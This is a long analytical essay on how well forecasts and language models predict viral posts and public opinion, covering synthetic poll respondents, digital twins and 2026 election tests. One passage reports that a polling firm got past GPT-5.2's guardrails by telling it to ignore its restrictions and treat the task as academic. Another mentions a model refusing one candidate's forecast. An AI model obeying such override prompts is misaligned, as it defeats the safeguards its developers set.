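An earlier experiment did let the same items succeed or fail several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, and each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

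The worlds ended up with different hits. The researchers measured each song's share of all downloads in a world and averaged the gap between every pair of worlds. A song with 8% of downloads in one world and 3% in another has a gap of 5 points. The gaps between worlds were larger than the gaps between random halves of the independent group. The gaps between worlds were even larger in a second experiment, which made the download counts harder to ignore by listing the songs in order of downloads. Popular songs also took a bigger share of downloads in every world than in the independent group.

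The mechanism is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success whatever the item's merits. A few early downloads, which depended partly on who happened to arrive first, made a song look popular and led later visitors to try it. Merit still mattered, since songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable shares of downloads, which suggests that hits are especially hard to forecast.

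Every world had the same songs and randomly assigned visitors, so a forecaster could not have used more knowledge of either to predict which world would favor which song. Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is much stronger in real markets, which also have advertisements and reviews. But they used unknown bands, which excluded the artist's existing fame, the kind of information that helped most on Twitter, so real releases might be more predictable than these songs.

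The experiment also gives a reason to distrust explanations of past hits. Someone who saw only one world could list what its top songs had in common and wrongly conclude that those features made them popular, when the same analysis of another world would have produced a different list.

### Watching the first few hours

Cumulative advantage makes an item's popularity harder to forecast before release, but easier to forecast once its early popularity is known. Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation between popularity so far and final popularity for Twitter hashtags, Weibo posts and physics papers. In all three cases, it rose with time, partly because the final count includes the early count and partly because early popularity attracts more attention.

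Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, show how much waiting improves a forecast. They tracked 46,578 memes in 25 Reddit communities and classed just under 5% of them as viral. They used a language model, Google's Gemini, to label each meme's content, including its humor, tone and intended audience, and a separate statistical model to make the forecasts. They trained the statistical model on memes posted up to mid-May 2025 and tested it on those from the rest of the month.

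The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of posts flagged by a model that are viral, and recall is the share of viral posts that it flags. The area is roughly the model's average precision as it goes from flagging very few posts to flagging every viral one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.05 here, which is the share of posts that are viral.

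| What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Content only | 0.13 |
| Everything known after 30 minutes | 0.43 |
| After 1 hour | 0.54 |
| After 2 hours | 0.65 |
| After 4 hours | 0.72 |
| After 7 hours | 0.80 |

Only the forecast based on content can be made before a meme is posted. Fine-tuned neural networks given the text or image directly did no better than the model using Gemini's labels, a limit Dogan and colleagues call a "content ceiling". But their definition of virality may exaggerate the contrast with the other forecasts. They divided each meme's votes and comments by the number of subscribers in its community, so community size directly affects the virality label. That label also depends partly on how fast votes arrived, and early speed was one of the model's inputs.

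*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with simpler targets, the growth of discussions on Bluesky and in three Reddit communities. The paper's own model, a neural network that follows who replied to whom, first made an ex-ante forecast from the opening post, its timing and facts about its author. For the number of people who would join a discussion in Reddit's r/Futurology, its mean squared error was 1.86 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 3.9. After three hours of replies, the factor fell to 1.9. Upvotes in r/Gaming were much harder to predict, with typical errors of more than ninefold at the start and still more than sevenfold after 90 minutes.

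Language models can help forecast a post's spread from early data without seeing its text. In *AutoCas*, Zheng, Gong and colleagues (2025) converted the first part of each cascade into a sequence of numbers describing who had shared the post and how those people were connected. They fed this sequence into a language model, which predicted the next stretch much as it would predict the next word in a sentence. They left the language model unchanged and trained only the small networks that translated data into and out of its format.

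On Weibo posts observed for half an hour, this approach cut the mean squared logarithmic error to 0.78, from 2.31 for the best of fifteen earlier methods. Replacing the language model with a small network trained from scratch gave worse results, so the language model's general training on sequences seems to help. But Zheng and colleagues split their cascades into training and test sets at random rather than by date, so the model could learn from cascades that ran at the same time as the ones it was tested on. Because the gain is so large, the test should be repeated with a split by date.

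Models of growth over time need early data too. Koong and Karniadakis (2026), in *Fractional Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Model Social Media Virality*, fitted equations to the first 24 hours of 348 posts on X (formerly Twitter). They used engagement in the first hour because follower counts alone predicted poorly how quickly a post would peak. Their best version closely reproduced 64% of the growth curves it had not trained on, compared with 44% for the best standard method. But it received the true value again at the start of each of four segments, so the test was closer to tracking a post than to forecasting it.

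An author can't use forecasts like these to decide what to write. Suppose a charity has two drafts of an appeal. The meme model's most useful input is a rapid run of early upvotes. Neither draft has any upvotes yet, and the charity can't add them by rewriting. If it publishes both, the model may soon identify the stronger one, but the charity wanted to choose between them before publishing.

### What language models can tell before publication

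When researchers ask a language model directly how popular something will be, the answers have often been close to useless. *Forecasting the Buzz* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 7,532 hashtags that trended on Weibo in late 2024 and tested forecasts on the most recent fifth. The models made ex-ante forecasts of each hashtag's total views, given only the hashtag, its posting time and examples of hashtags at different levels of popularity. The rank correlation between predicted and actual views (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for an unrelated one) was 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier hashtags scored about 0.3.

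The language models were more useful for commentary than for direct forecasting. Xu and colleagues had them write a short assessment of each hashtag's topic, likely audience and timing, then added that text to the statistical models' inputs. With o3-mini's assessments, the correlation for one statistical model rose from 0.30 to 0.39, and most of the gain came from the comments on topic. A weaker language model's assessments made the same statistical model slightly worse. So o3-mini's assessments did contain relevant information about what attracts attention on Weibo, but o3-mini couldn't use it to produce good numerical forecasts.

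The errors shrank only slightly, with the typical miss falling from a factor of about 2.9 to 2.8. All the hashtags had already trended, so the test doesn't show whether the method could pick them out from the far larger number that never did.

*Reddit-V* (El-amrany, Brust and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight small open models could predict which Reddit posts would go viral, defined as reaching the top fifth for both upvotes and comments. The prompt included upvotes from the first hour and the tone of the comments, so the forecasts were not strictly made before any engagement, although the paper presents them that way. The models scored between 0.33 and 0.40 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. CLIP, an older model that links images with text, scored 0.475 after fine-tuning on the posts.

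These scores are difficult to interpret because El-amrany and colleagues don't explain how they balanced the two classes. Two of the models scored 0.333, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer if half the posts were viral and both classes counted equally. Under those conditions, a coin toss would score 0.5, higher than all eight models. The results are good evidence that small models fail when asked this way, but little evidence about how large ones would do.

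Models might do better if they knew what the public was paying attention to that week. In *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 788,873 posts from ten Reddit communities between 2021 and 2023. They represented each post's text with a small language model and trained a classifier to predict whether the post would be in roughly the top tenth of its community. Given the text, the community and the posting time, the classifier scored 0.343 on a precision-recall measure, where guessing would score about 0.10.

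The researchers then added the year of posting and the Wikipedia articles whose readership had jumped in the previous seven days. The score rose to 0.358, with nearly all of the gain coming from the year. Wikipedia trends added only a further 0.003, which is within the margin of error. Perhaps a week of past trends misses stories that break on the same day, or perhaps the title already shows whether a topic is current. Someone could know nearly all of these inputs before posting, but the researchers chose the test posts at random from the same three years as the training posts. They say they were not testing forecasts of the future, and a real forecast would probably do somewhat worse.

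Sahu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between language models and specialized ones. On Bluesky, they tested a language model with no examples, with four similar past discussions, and after fine-tuning. All three versions did worse than their specialized reply-tracking network on every measure of popularity, even when forecasting from the opening post, before there were any replies to track. The network's advantage there can't have come from seeing the shape of the discussion, so the language model may have been weak at estimating quantities.

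*Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors* (Kayal, Mettes and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. In this study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the popularity of YouTube videos from their titles, descriptions, captions and written summaries of their frames. Without fine-tuning, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 80% for a neural network trained on the videos' content and 54% for always giving the more common answer. Adding the network's prediction to the prompt raised Claude's accuracy to 85.5%. The forecast used no view counts or other audience data, so its inputs were ex ante.

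The question was much easier than those in the other studies, however. Every video had already made a national list of trending videos, and the test kept only the extremes. Claude had to separate "global big hits", in the top quarter for both views and number of countries, from "local hits", in the bottom quarter for both. A video's content can reveal a lot about which group it belongs to. For example, cricket highlights with Hindi commentary are unlikely to trend in Brazil. Leakage is also possible, since the videos trended between 2021 and early 2023 and the model came out later. Kayal and colleagues show that a language model can recognize broad appeal, but picking the next hit out of a day's uploads is a much harder task.

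### Why most alarms would be false

Picking hits out of a day's uploads is hard even for an accurate model, because hits are so rare. Suppose 1 post in 1,000 goes viral, and a detector catches 90% of viral posts while raising a false alarm on 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 posts, 100 go viral and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the remaining 99,900, or 4,995 posts. The share of its alarms that are right is

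90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The detector still classifies about 95% of all posts correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.9% correctly. The detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%, while catching 90% of the viral posts, for half of its alarms to be right.

Actual detectors perform worse than this. Somvanshi and colleagues' classifier caught 53% of viral posts and raised false alarms on 12% of the others. About 32% of its alarms were correct, but only because their definition of viral covered nearly a tenth of all posts. If the same rates held for something that happens to 1 post in 1,000, about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more viral posts. At a higher threshold, 71% of the classifier's alarms were correct, but it caught fewer than 3% of viral posts.

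Such a detector could still help someone who can produce and post hundreds of items at almost no cost, because in the worked example a flagged post is about 18 times as likely to go viral as a post chosen at random. It would be of little use to an advertiser with money for only one campaign, since a flagged post has just a 1.8% chance of going viral.

### Could better models raise the ceiling?

In Martin and colleagues' terms, a better model gets closer to the ceiling by estimating skill more accurately, but it can't predict luck. In the simulations, the forecaster knew each post's contagiousness exactly, but the best score in one fairly realistic case was still only 0.60. In Music Lab, the winners depended partly on who arrived early and what they happened to choose, which nobody could have predicted from the songs.

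Forecasts may still have a good deal of room to improve before they reach the ceiling. The 0.48 on Twitter is the best that one set of features achieved in 2015, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit. Those content features were far cruder than what GPT-4o, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet could extract, and these models themselves date from 2024 or early 2025. Stronger models beat weaker ones when asked about headlines, and o3-mini's comments on hashtags were more useful than those of a small Llama model. Newer models therefore probably judge content better than the tests above suggest.

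An outcome that looks random to a post's author may be fairly predictable to the platform, which knows which users are online and which posts its algorithm is about to promote. More of this information would raise the limit on forecast accuracy for those who have it, but a more capable language model would not supply it to an outsider. A platform's design can also make outcomes less predictable. Listing songs by popularity did this in the Music Lab experiment, and a feed that heavily promotes whatever does well in its first minutes might do the same.

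The limit on accuracy is also lower for some questions than for others. Forecasting the exact size of a cascade requires predicting every chance event that affects its spread. An author choosing between two drafts for the same account only needs to judge which would reach more people on average, and can be right about that with no idea how many people either will reach.

A platform could measure the ceiling on predictability directly by showing the same new posts to several separate groups of users, as Salganik and colleagues did with songs. The differences between groups would show how much of a post's spread is due to chance, and any forecast error beyond that would come from the model. The language model studies above have only one outcome for each post, so they can't separate the two sources of error this way.

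## Reproducing a poll: the Pew and Verasight tests of synthetic respondents

Luck accounts for much of the difficulty in forecasting how far a single post will spread, but in a poll most of it averages out. One resident's view of the mayor may depend on a pothole or a bad morning, but the approval rate among 1,000 randomly chosen residents will usually be within about 3 points of the city's true figure. A language model might therefore find it easier to estimate the level of public opinion than to predict a post's spread, and companies already sell synthetic respondents on that premise. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) lists ten such companies, including the established polling firm Ipsos.

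### From a profile to a percentage

A silicon sample starts with a list of people, real or invented, whose ages, incomes, home towns and party loyalties resemble the population's. A program turns each profile into a prompt. In a poll about the mayor, one prompt might read:

"You are a 34-year-old electrician. You finished high school, rent an apartment on the east side and usually vote Republican. Do you approve or disapprove of the way the mayor is doing the job? Reply with approve, disapprove or not sure."

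The model assigns a probability to each reply, say 0.30 to "approve", 0.60 to "disapprove" and 0.10 to "not sure". Usually the program picks one reply at random according to those probabilities and records it as the electrician's answer. If the researcher has access to the probabilities, the program can record all three instead, which removes the noise added by picking at random. The program then moves on to the next profile.

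The last step is weighting, which works as it does in an ordinary poll. If respondent i has weight wᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for "approve" and 0 for anything else, the estimate is

approval = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose 300 of 500 profiles have a college degree, but only 40% of the city's adults do. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and everyone else gets 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. If 55% of the graduates and 40% of the others approve, the unweighted result is 49% and the weighted result is 46%. Weighting corrects only the mix of people in the sample. If the model's answers misrepresent what electricians think, that error remains in the total even when the sample has the right share of electricians.

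Profiles range from a few demographic facts to what the industry calls a digital twin, a model of one particular person. A twin's prompt may contain an interview transcript or hundreds of the person's earlier survey answers.

### Close averages, missing disagreement

Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sample" in 2023. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short backstories of real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with theirs. The match was close enough for them to suggest that one model contains the views of many groups, and that a suitable description will bring out the right ones. Voting was a favorable test, though, because the backstories included party and ideology, which are enough to guess most Americans' votes.

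In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play respondents from the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, and rate their feelings toward social and political groups from 0 to 100. The model's average ratings were close to the survey's, but its individual ratings varied less than people's did. The statistical relationships between respondents' traits and their ratings also often differed from those in the survey. Small changes in the prompt's wording shifted the results, and the same prompt gave significantly different results three months later.

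Missing variation is a bigger defect than it sounds. The variance of a set of ratings has two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Suppose a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Democrats rate labor unions at 70 on average and Republicans at 30, with a standard deviation of 25 within each party. The variance between parties is 20² = 400 and the variance within them is 25² = 625, so party accounts for 39% of the total. If a silicon sample gets both party averages exactly right but has a standard deviation of only 8 within each party, the variance within parties drops to 64 and party accounts for 86% of the total. The sample would show almost no overlap between the parties' ratings, although the real country has a great deal.

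On yes-or-no questions, the same defect pushes a group's percentage toward 0 or 100. If 65% of Democrats support a policy, "support" is the best single guess for each Democrat, so a model that always gives its best guess will report 100% support. Actual models are less extreme, but any tendency to favor the most likely answer shifts the figure in the same direction.

The national total can hide this completely. Say 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support the policy, but the silicon sample puts support at 95% and 5%. If the parties are equal in size, both totals are 50%. In a city where 60% of residents are Democrats and the rest are Republicans, true support is 53%, but the silicon sample gives 59%. A method that looks accurate in a closely divided country can fail in a city where one party has a clear majority. It would also badly mislead a campaign looking for persuadable Republicans.

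### Pew's experiment

Pew Research Center tested synthetic respondents using current models and its own high-quality polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) used digital twins to produce synthetic surveys and compared the results with people's actual answers. They concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

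The errors were the kind to expect from the arithmetic above. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same study, Smith and colleagues report that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Bisbee and colleagues had found the same problem in ChatGPT 3.5, and richer profiles and two more years of AI progress had not removed it.

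Models may do especially poorly on Black adults and Republicans for different reasons. For Black adults, a model may rely too heavily on what the label usually implies. Black Americans vote overwhelmingly Democratic, but their opinions on many issues are much more divided than their votes, so a model that infers the opinions from the votes will overstate how much they agree with one another. For Republicans, the problem may be the training text, if it contains more descriptions of conservatives by other people than explanations by conservatives of their own views. Pew's results are compatible with both explanations but don't establish either.

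Pew was hardly neutral. Two days before the study came out, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) restated Pew's policy that only real people answer its surveys and that it does not use AI to create or model public opinion. In a question-and-answer page that May, Pew had also warned that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. But the study's appendices set out the prompts and every variable in the profiles, so a company that believes Pew's twins were badly built can try to build better ones.

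*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), a study from outside the polling industry, asked three leading models to answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

A model can do worse than this crude rule even when it correctly predicts which group is more supportive. Suppose 48% of men and 52% of women support a new bus line. Giving both groups the average of 50% misses by 2 points each. A model that exaggerates the gap, predicting 38% and 62%, gets the direction right but misses by 10 points each. The rule has an unfair advantage, though, because it uses the average from the real survey, which nobody has before running one. Ratto's comparison therefore doesn't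 show how well a model can guess a national total. It also doesn't show whether the persona details helped or hurt, since a model that gets the overall level wrong can do worse than the rule even if it gets the differences between groups right.

Ratto also found that the models shrank the differences between groups on some topics and rarely identified which groups differed most. They tended to erase differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Different models sometimes distorted the same group's answers to the same question in different directions, so a pollster could not apply the same correction to all of them.

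### Verasight's experiments

The most detailed error figures come from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and would lose business if synthetic ones worked. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), which reports the company's first test, compared synthetic answers with those of 1,500 real respondents. The average error on overall results ranged from 4 points with the best model to 23 points with the worst, and the average error for demographic subgroups was 8 points. Errors were larger still on questions that went beyond the models' training data.

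Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* tried a better model, GPT-5, and additional information about each respondent, and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. On a question about immigration, the synthetic sample was off by 11.3 points.

In December 2025, Verasight invited other pollsters and market researchers to submit questions instead of choosing them itself, which makes it less likely that the questions were picked because models would answer them badly. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the company asked 2,000 American adults these questions and had a model answer for each person based on their demographic traits. The synthetic answers did not match the human pattern on either political or non-political questions, and the model never chose some answer options that people did.

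According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had guardrails against generating attitudes for minority groups. Verasight got around them in that test by adding a passage to the prompt that told the model to ignore its restrictions and treat the task as an academic experiment. When a developer updates a commercial model, the model could give a pollster different results, or stop producing them, without any change in public opinion.

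*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments that were Verasight's most direct imitation of the commercial products. Their digital-twin system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on President Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would support for Congress. Both differences are smaller than the 3-point margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people, so on these questions the synthetic sample was about as close as a second human poll might have been.

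On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Morris and colleagues call this roughly seven times worse, but that ratio compares the worst result with the best. Their error of nearly 7 points in a test of sample size is a better guide to what a customer should expect. Even an error of that size could make a policy with 47% support appear to have 54%.

The sample-size test is informative because it separates two kinds of error. In a human poll, ten times as many respondents cut the sampling error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Morris and colleagues went from 500 synthetic respondents to 5,000, and the error went from 6.8 points to 6.7. The general relationship, using typical (root-mean-square) errors, is

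total error² = shared error² + sampling error²

For a share near 50%, 500 independent respondents have a sampling error of about 2.2 points. If the total error is 6.8 points, the error common to all respondents must be about 6.4, and going to 5,000 respondents could only reduce the total to about 6.5. The gain is small because the same model produced all the twins, so the additional 4,500 mostly repeated the same mistakes. The usual margin of error for 5,000 respondents would be 1.4 points, far smaller than a typical miss.

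Using newer models, combining several models and adding live news did not help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse. The result for live news is the most surprising, because missing information about recent events seems a natural reason for a model to do badly on new questions. But news coverage is mostly about what happened, and the poll was meant to measure how many people noticed and whom they blamed.

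Companies that sell synthetic surveys could still object that their own systems are better than Morris and colleagues' replicas of common industry approaches. Publishing predictions for new questions before the human results are in would settle this. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* has since scored published synthetic polls in this way, and they missed by more than ordinary polling averages did.

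### Accurate where polls are plentiful

Presidential approval is one of the most frequently polled questions in the United States. A model's training data contains thousands of reports of the overall figure and of how it breaks down by party, age and race. A silicon sample may be reproducing those reports, with the model basing the answers of 5,000 imaginary people on the published figures, so that adding the answers up gives roughly the published total again.

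Verasight's results can't rule out a second explanation. Opinions of a president follow party lines closely, so a profile that includes party already contains most of the answer. Opinions on zoning or data privacy follow party lines less closely, so the same profile is much less useful for predicting them. In its second report, Verasight describes the questions that models handled well as both frequently asked and highly polarized. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test new questions that are sharply partisan and old questions on which the parties agree.

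An experiment on moral judgment gives some support to the familiarity explanation. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research, on which models and people had given similar ratings. The models' ratings matched people's significantly less well on the new versions, though the size of the drop varied by model. Models applying something like human moral judgment should have followed people's reactions to the new wording as well as to the old. Schröder and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check the match again for each new experiment. Although moral ratings are not poll answers, pollsters also reword questions all the time and have to write new ones for every new event.

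Whatever its cause, the familiarity pattern limits how useful synthetic samples are to customers. They do well on questions where the no-change baseline also does well. On presidential approval, for example, anyone can look up last week's polls for free, and those will usually be within a couple of points too. Customers pay for a new poll when there is no earlier one to look up, because the candidate is unknown, a scandal has just broken or nobody has asked about the proposal before. Smith and colleagues examined such "timely and topical" questions separately. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the website of the election forecaster Nate Silver, makes the underlying point that a poll collects new data, whereas a synthetic sample predicts from old data.

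Polls of real people can also contain bad data. In the same question-and-answer page, Pew Research Center estimates what a fraudster could earn from surveys that anyone can join online. Five bot accounts that each took 200 surveys a day, at a dollar a survey, would earn $30,000 a month. The same fraud would earn about $22 on Pew's own panel, which selects its members at random and gives each a single account. Cheap online polls may therefore already contain many synthetic respondents, which would make them unreliable benchmarks for testing silicon samples.

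### Better twins and direct questions

*Twin-2K-500* summarizes the most favorable result for digital twins, which comes from Park and colleagues (2024). They interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave a language model the transcripts. The resulting twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The comparison with people's own consistency is fair, since nobody can expect a twin to match a person's answers better than that person does, but it gives a higher figure than raw accuracy. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means the twin gives the same answer as the person 68% of the time.

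*Twin-2K-500*, a collection of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, allows a harder test. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used twins with that much information in 19 preregistered studies, covering 164 outcomes that ranged from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it simulated averaged only about 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information. They stereotyped people, differed too little from one another and behaved more rationally than the people they simulated.

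These two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 80% of people say yes to a question, twins that always answer yes are right 80% of the time, but their answers don't distinguish the people who say no. The General Social Survey also repeats much the same questions year after year, while the 19 studies included material that the twins could not have seen. And an interview may reveal more about a person than 500 fixed questions do.

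Researchers can also ask the model directly what share of a group would choose each answer, instead of having it play individual respondents. This avoids one cause of the missing disagreement, because a model that correctly estimates that 65% of Democrats support a policy may still answer "support" nearly every time it plays a Democrat. Suh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict these percentages, using 3,362 questions from established opinion surveys. This reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46% compared with methods that relied on prompting, and much of the benefit carried over to surveys and groups outside the training data.

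The improvement resembles what Jung and An found for headlines, where a model trained on readers' behavior did far better than one that was only prompted. But training on survey data solves less of the problem. Upworthy's readers reacted to the wording in front of them, and thousands of past tests showed how readers responded to similar wording. Opinion on a new survey question can depend on a recent event that none of the training surveys covered.

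### Combining synthetic and real respondents

A cautious pollster might interview a small number of people and use the twins only to stretch those interviews further. Suppose the pollster builds twins for 5,000 residents and interviews 200 of them. The corrected estimate is

estimate = H + λ(T₅₀₀₀ − T₂₀₀)

where H is the approval rate among the 200 people, T₂₀₀ is the rate among their own twins, T₅₀₀₀ is the rate among all the twins and λ determines how much the twins count. If H is 44%, T₂₀₀ is 54% and T₅₀₀₀ is 52%, the twins suggest that the 200 interviewees happen to like the mayor slightly more than the city does. With λ = 1, the estimate falls to 42%. It makes no difference that the twins are about 10 points too favorable, because that bias appears in both T terms and cancels.

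What does matter is whether the twins can tell one person from another. With many twins and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(1 − ρ²) × (variance from the 200 interviews alone)

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. If ρ were 0.8, the twins would make 200 interviews worth about 556. At 0.20, the average in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they would make 200 interviews worth about 208. A careless pollster could even lose by it. With λ = 1 and twins that vary as much as people do, a correlation of 0.20 leaves the 200 interviews worth only 125, and the pollster would have done better to ignore the twins.

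## Following opinion over time: the 2024 campaign, the 2026 Senate races and long-running panels

A silicon sample estimates public opinion at one moment. Following opinion over weeks or years is harder, because the model has to change its estimate when opinion changes and keep it steady otherwise.

### Nine models during the 2024 campaign

Parikh and colleagues used the near-daily record of model answers described earlier to test how well models tracked the favorability of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. They compared the answers with five national polls from late July to late October 2024, picked at random from an archive.

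All nine models that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favorability. The median forecast was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o forecast well above 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an unusually low forecast of 42% on September 23.

The errors for Trump were smaller, mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. The models were too high compared with an ABC News and Ipsos poll of all adults but too low compared with a Quinnipiac poll of likely voters, even though both polls ran on the same five days in August. Some of the apparent error on Trump is therefore disagreement between pollsters, but that can't explain why every model was too high on Harris.

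Parikh and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training text. It contained a decade of coverage of Trump's standing with the public, but Harris had been a presidential candidate for only a few months. The text may also have drawn too heavily on news outlets and online communities that liked her.

Giving the models web search did not consistently help. The versions with search changed their answers more often but still rated Harris too highly. Search results can also be wrong. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found that the firm appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races.

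When search does help, the improvement may come mostly from the polls it finds. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, an informal test two weeks before the 2026 midterms, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls and betting markets before making a prediction. All ten correctly predicted a Democratic Senate. Without that material, six of them predicted that Republicans would keep it.

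Many of the 2024 models repeated the same answer for days, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout the campaign. The models were told to predict the November exit poll, a single fixed number, and a good forecast of such a number should change only when there is relevant news. The repeated answers may therefore not be a failure to track opinion. The five benchmark polls measured opinion weeks or months before the exit poll, and most did not limit the sample to likely voters. The study is therefore better evidence about levels of support than about shifts. For example, a forecast above 80% for Harris was far off whichever date we compare it with.

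The models are also old now, and the question was about as simple as possible. Parikh and colleagues point out that their results don't show what models can do when optimized for accuracy. Some models refused to answer. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, forecast Trump's favorability but refused to forecast Harris's.

### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

Verasight's test on the 2026 midterms used a current model and a much more careful method, and leakage was impossible because nobody had voted yet. Morris, Leff and Enns started with a table that divides the electorate into 21 million kinds of people and adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. For each of 14 states with a competitive Senate race, they drew 1,000 personas from the table and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate how likely each was to vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts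 five weeks before election day.

The synthetic sample's forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same date. The forecasts were correct about the winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls in 10. Both were too favorable to Republicans, by an average of 5.7 points for the synthetic sample and 3.8 for the polls.

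We can separate this overall lean from the errors that varied between states, using

error² = lean² + scatter²

The scatter is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the synthetic sample and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1, for the polls. Nearly two-thirds of the difference in squared error therefore comes from the lean. The synthetic sample mainly underestimated how far the whole country had moved toward the Democrats. It was not much worse than the polls at telling one state from another.

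Its largest errors were for young voters, independents who leaned toward neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. It is a good guess that someone who voted in 2024 and identifies with a party will vote for the same party again. There is no such guess for these groups, and they may account for much of a shift.

The synthetic sample usually got the direction of differences between groups right but underestimated their size, whereas Pew's twins tended to exaggerate them. One possible reason for the contrast is that Morris and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities instead of one answer per persona, which avoids pushing groups toward unanimity.

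The synthetic sample understated Democratic support in 2026 by more than the polls did, so averaging the two would have increased the polls' lean from 3.8 points to about 4.8. The polls' errors should have made them unusually easy to beat for a forecaster who could judge the electorate independently. *How polls, forecasts got Mississippi Senate race so wrong* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that polls understated Democratic support by an average of 3.4 points across 88 contests that Morris reviewed. In Mississippi, every legitimate public poll had the Republican ahead, and the Democrat won. The final polling average also had the wrong leader in South Carolina's Senate race, according to *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026).

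Some voters may have changed their minds in the last five weeks, which no forecast frozen in September could have captured. But late changes probably don't explain most of the lean, because final polls leaned much the same way. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' last surveys in up to six toss-up Senate races. Their average errors on the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat.

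Fourteen races are also too few to rank two methods with much confidence, especially when the errors all come from the same election, so a difference of one correctly predicted winner means very little. Still, the result rules out a large advantage for this synthetic sample on the kind of question where knowing a persona's party helps most.

### A silicon sample that leaned the other way

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, tried to make personas answer more like people. They gave each persona a biography and memories of major events, and gave some of them news to read. The personas then followed a series of steps, based on psychological research into how people answer surveys, before stating whether they would vote and for whom. The researchers ran this for one week of the 2026 House campaign and weighted the answers to match the electorate.

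The personas gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits had been less favorable to Democrats, so the extra detail moved the estimate toward the polling average and then far past it. Personas that read news also leaned more Democratic than those that answered from memory, though this difference is very uncertain.

The personas' error was measured against other polls, not votes. Since polls understated the Democrats in 2026, the true error was probably smaller than 10 points. Jonaitis and colleagues don't claim to have established how accurate the method is, and they list leftward bias among its unsolved problems.

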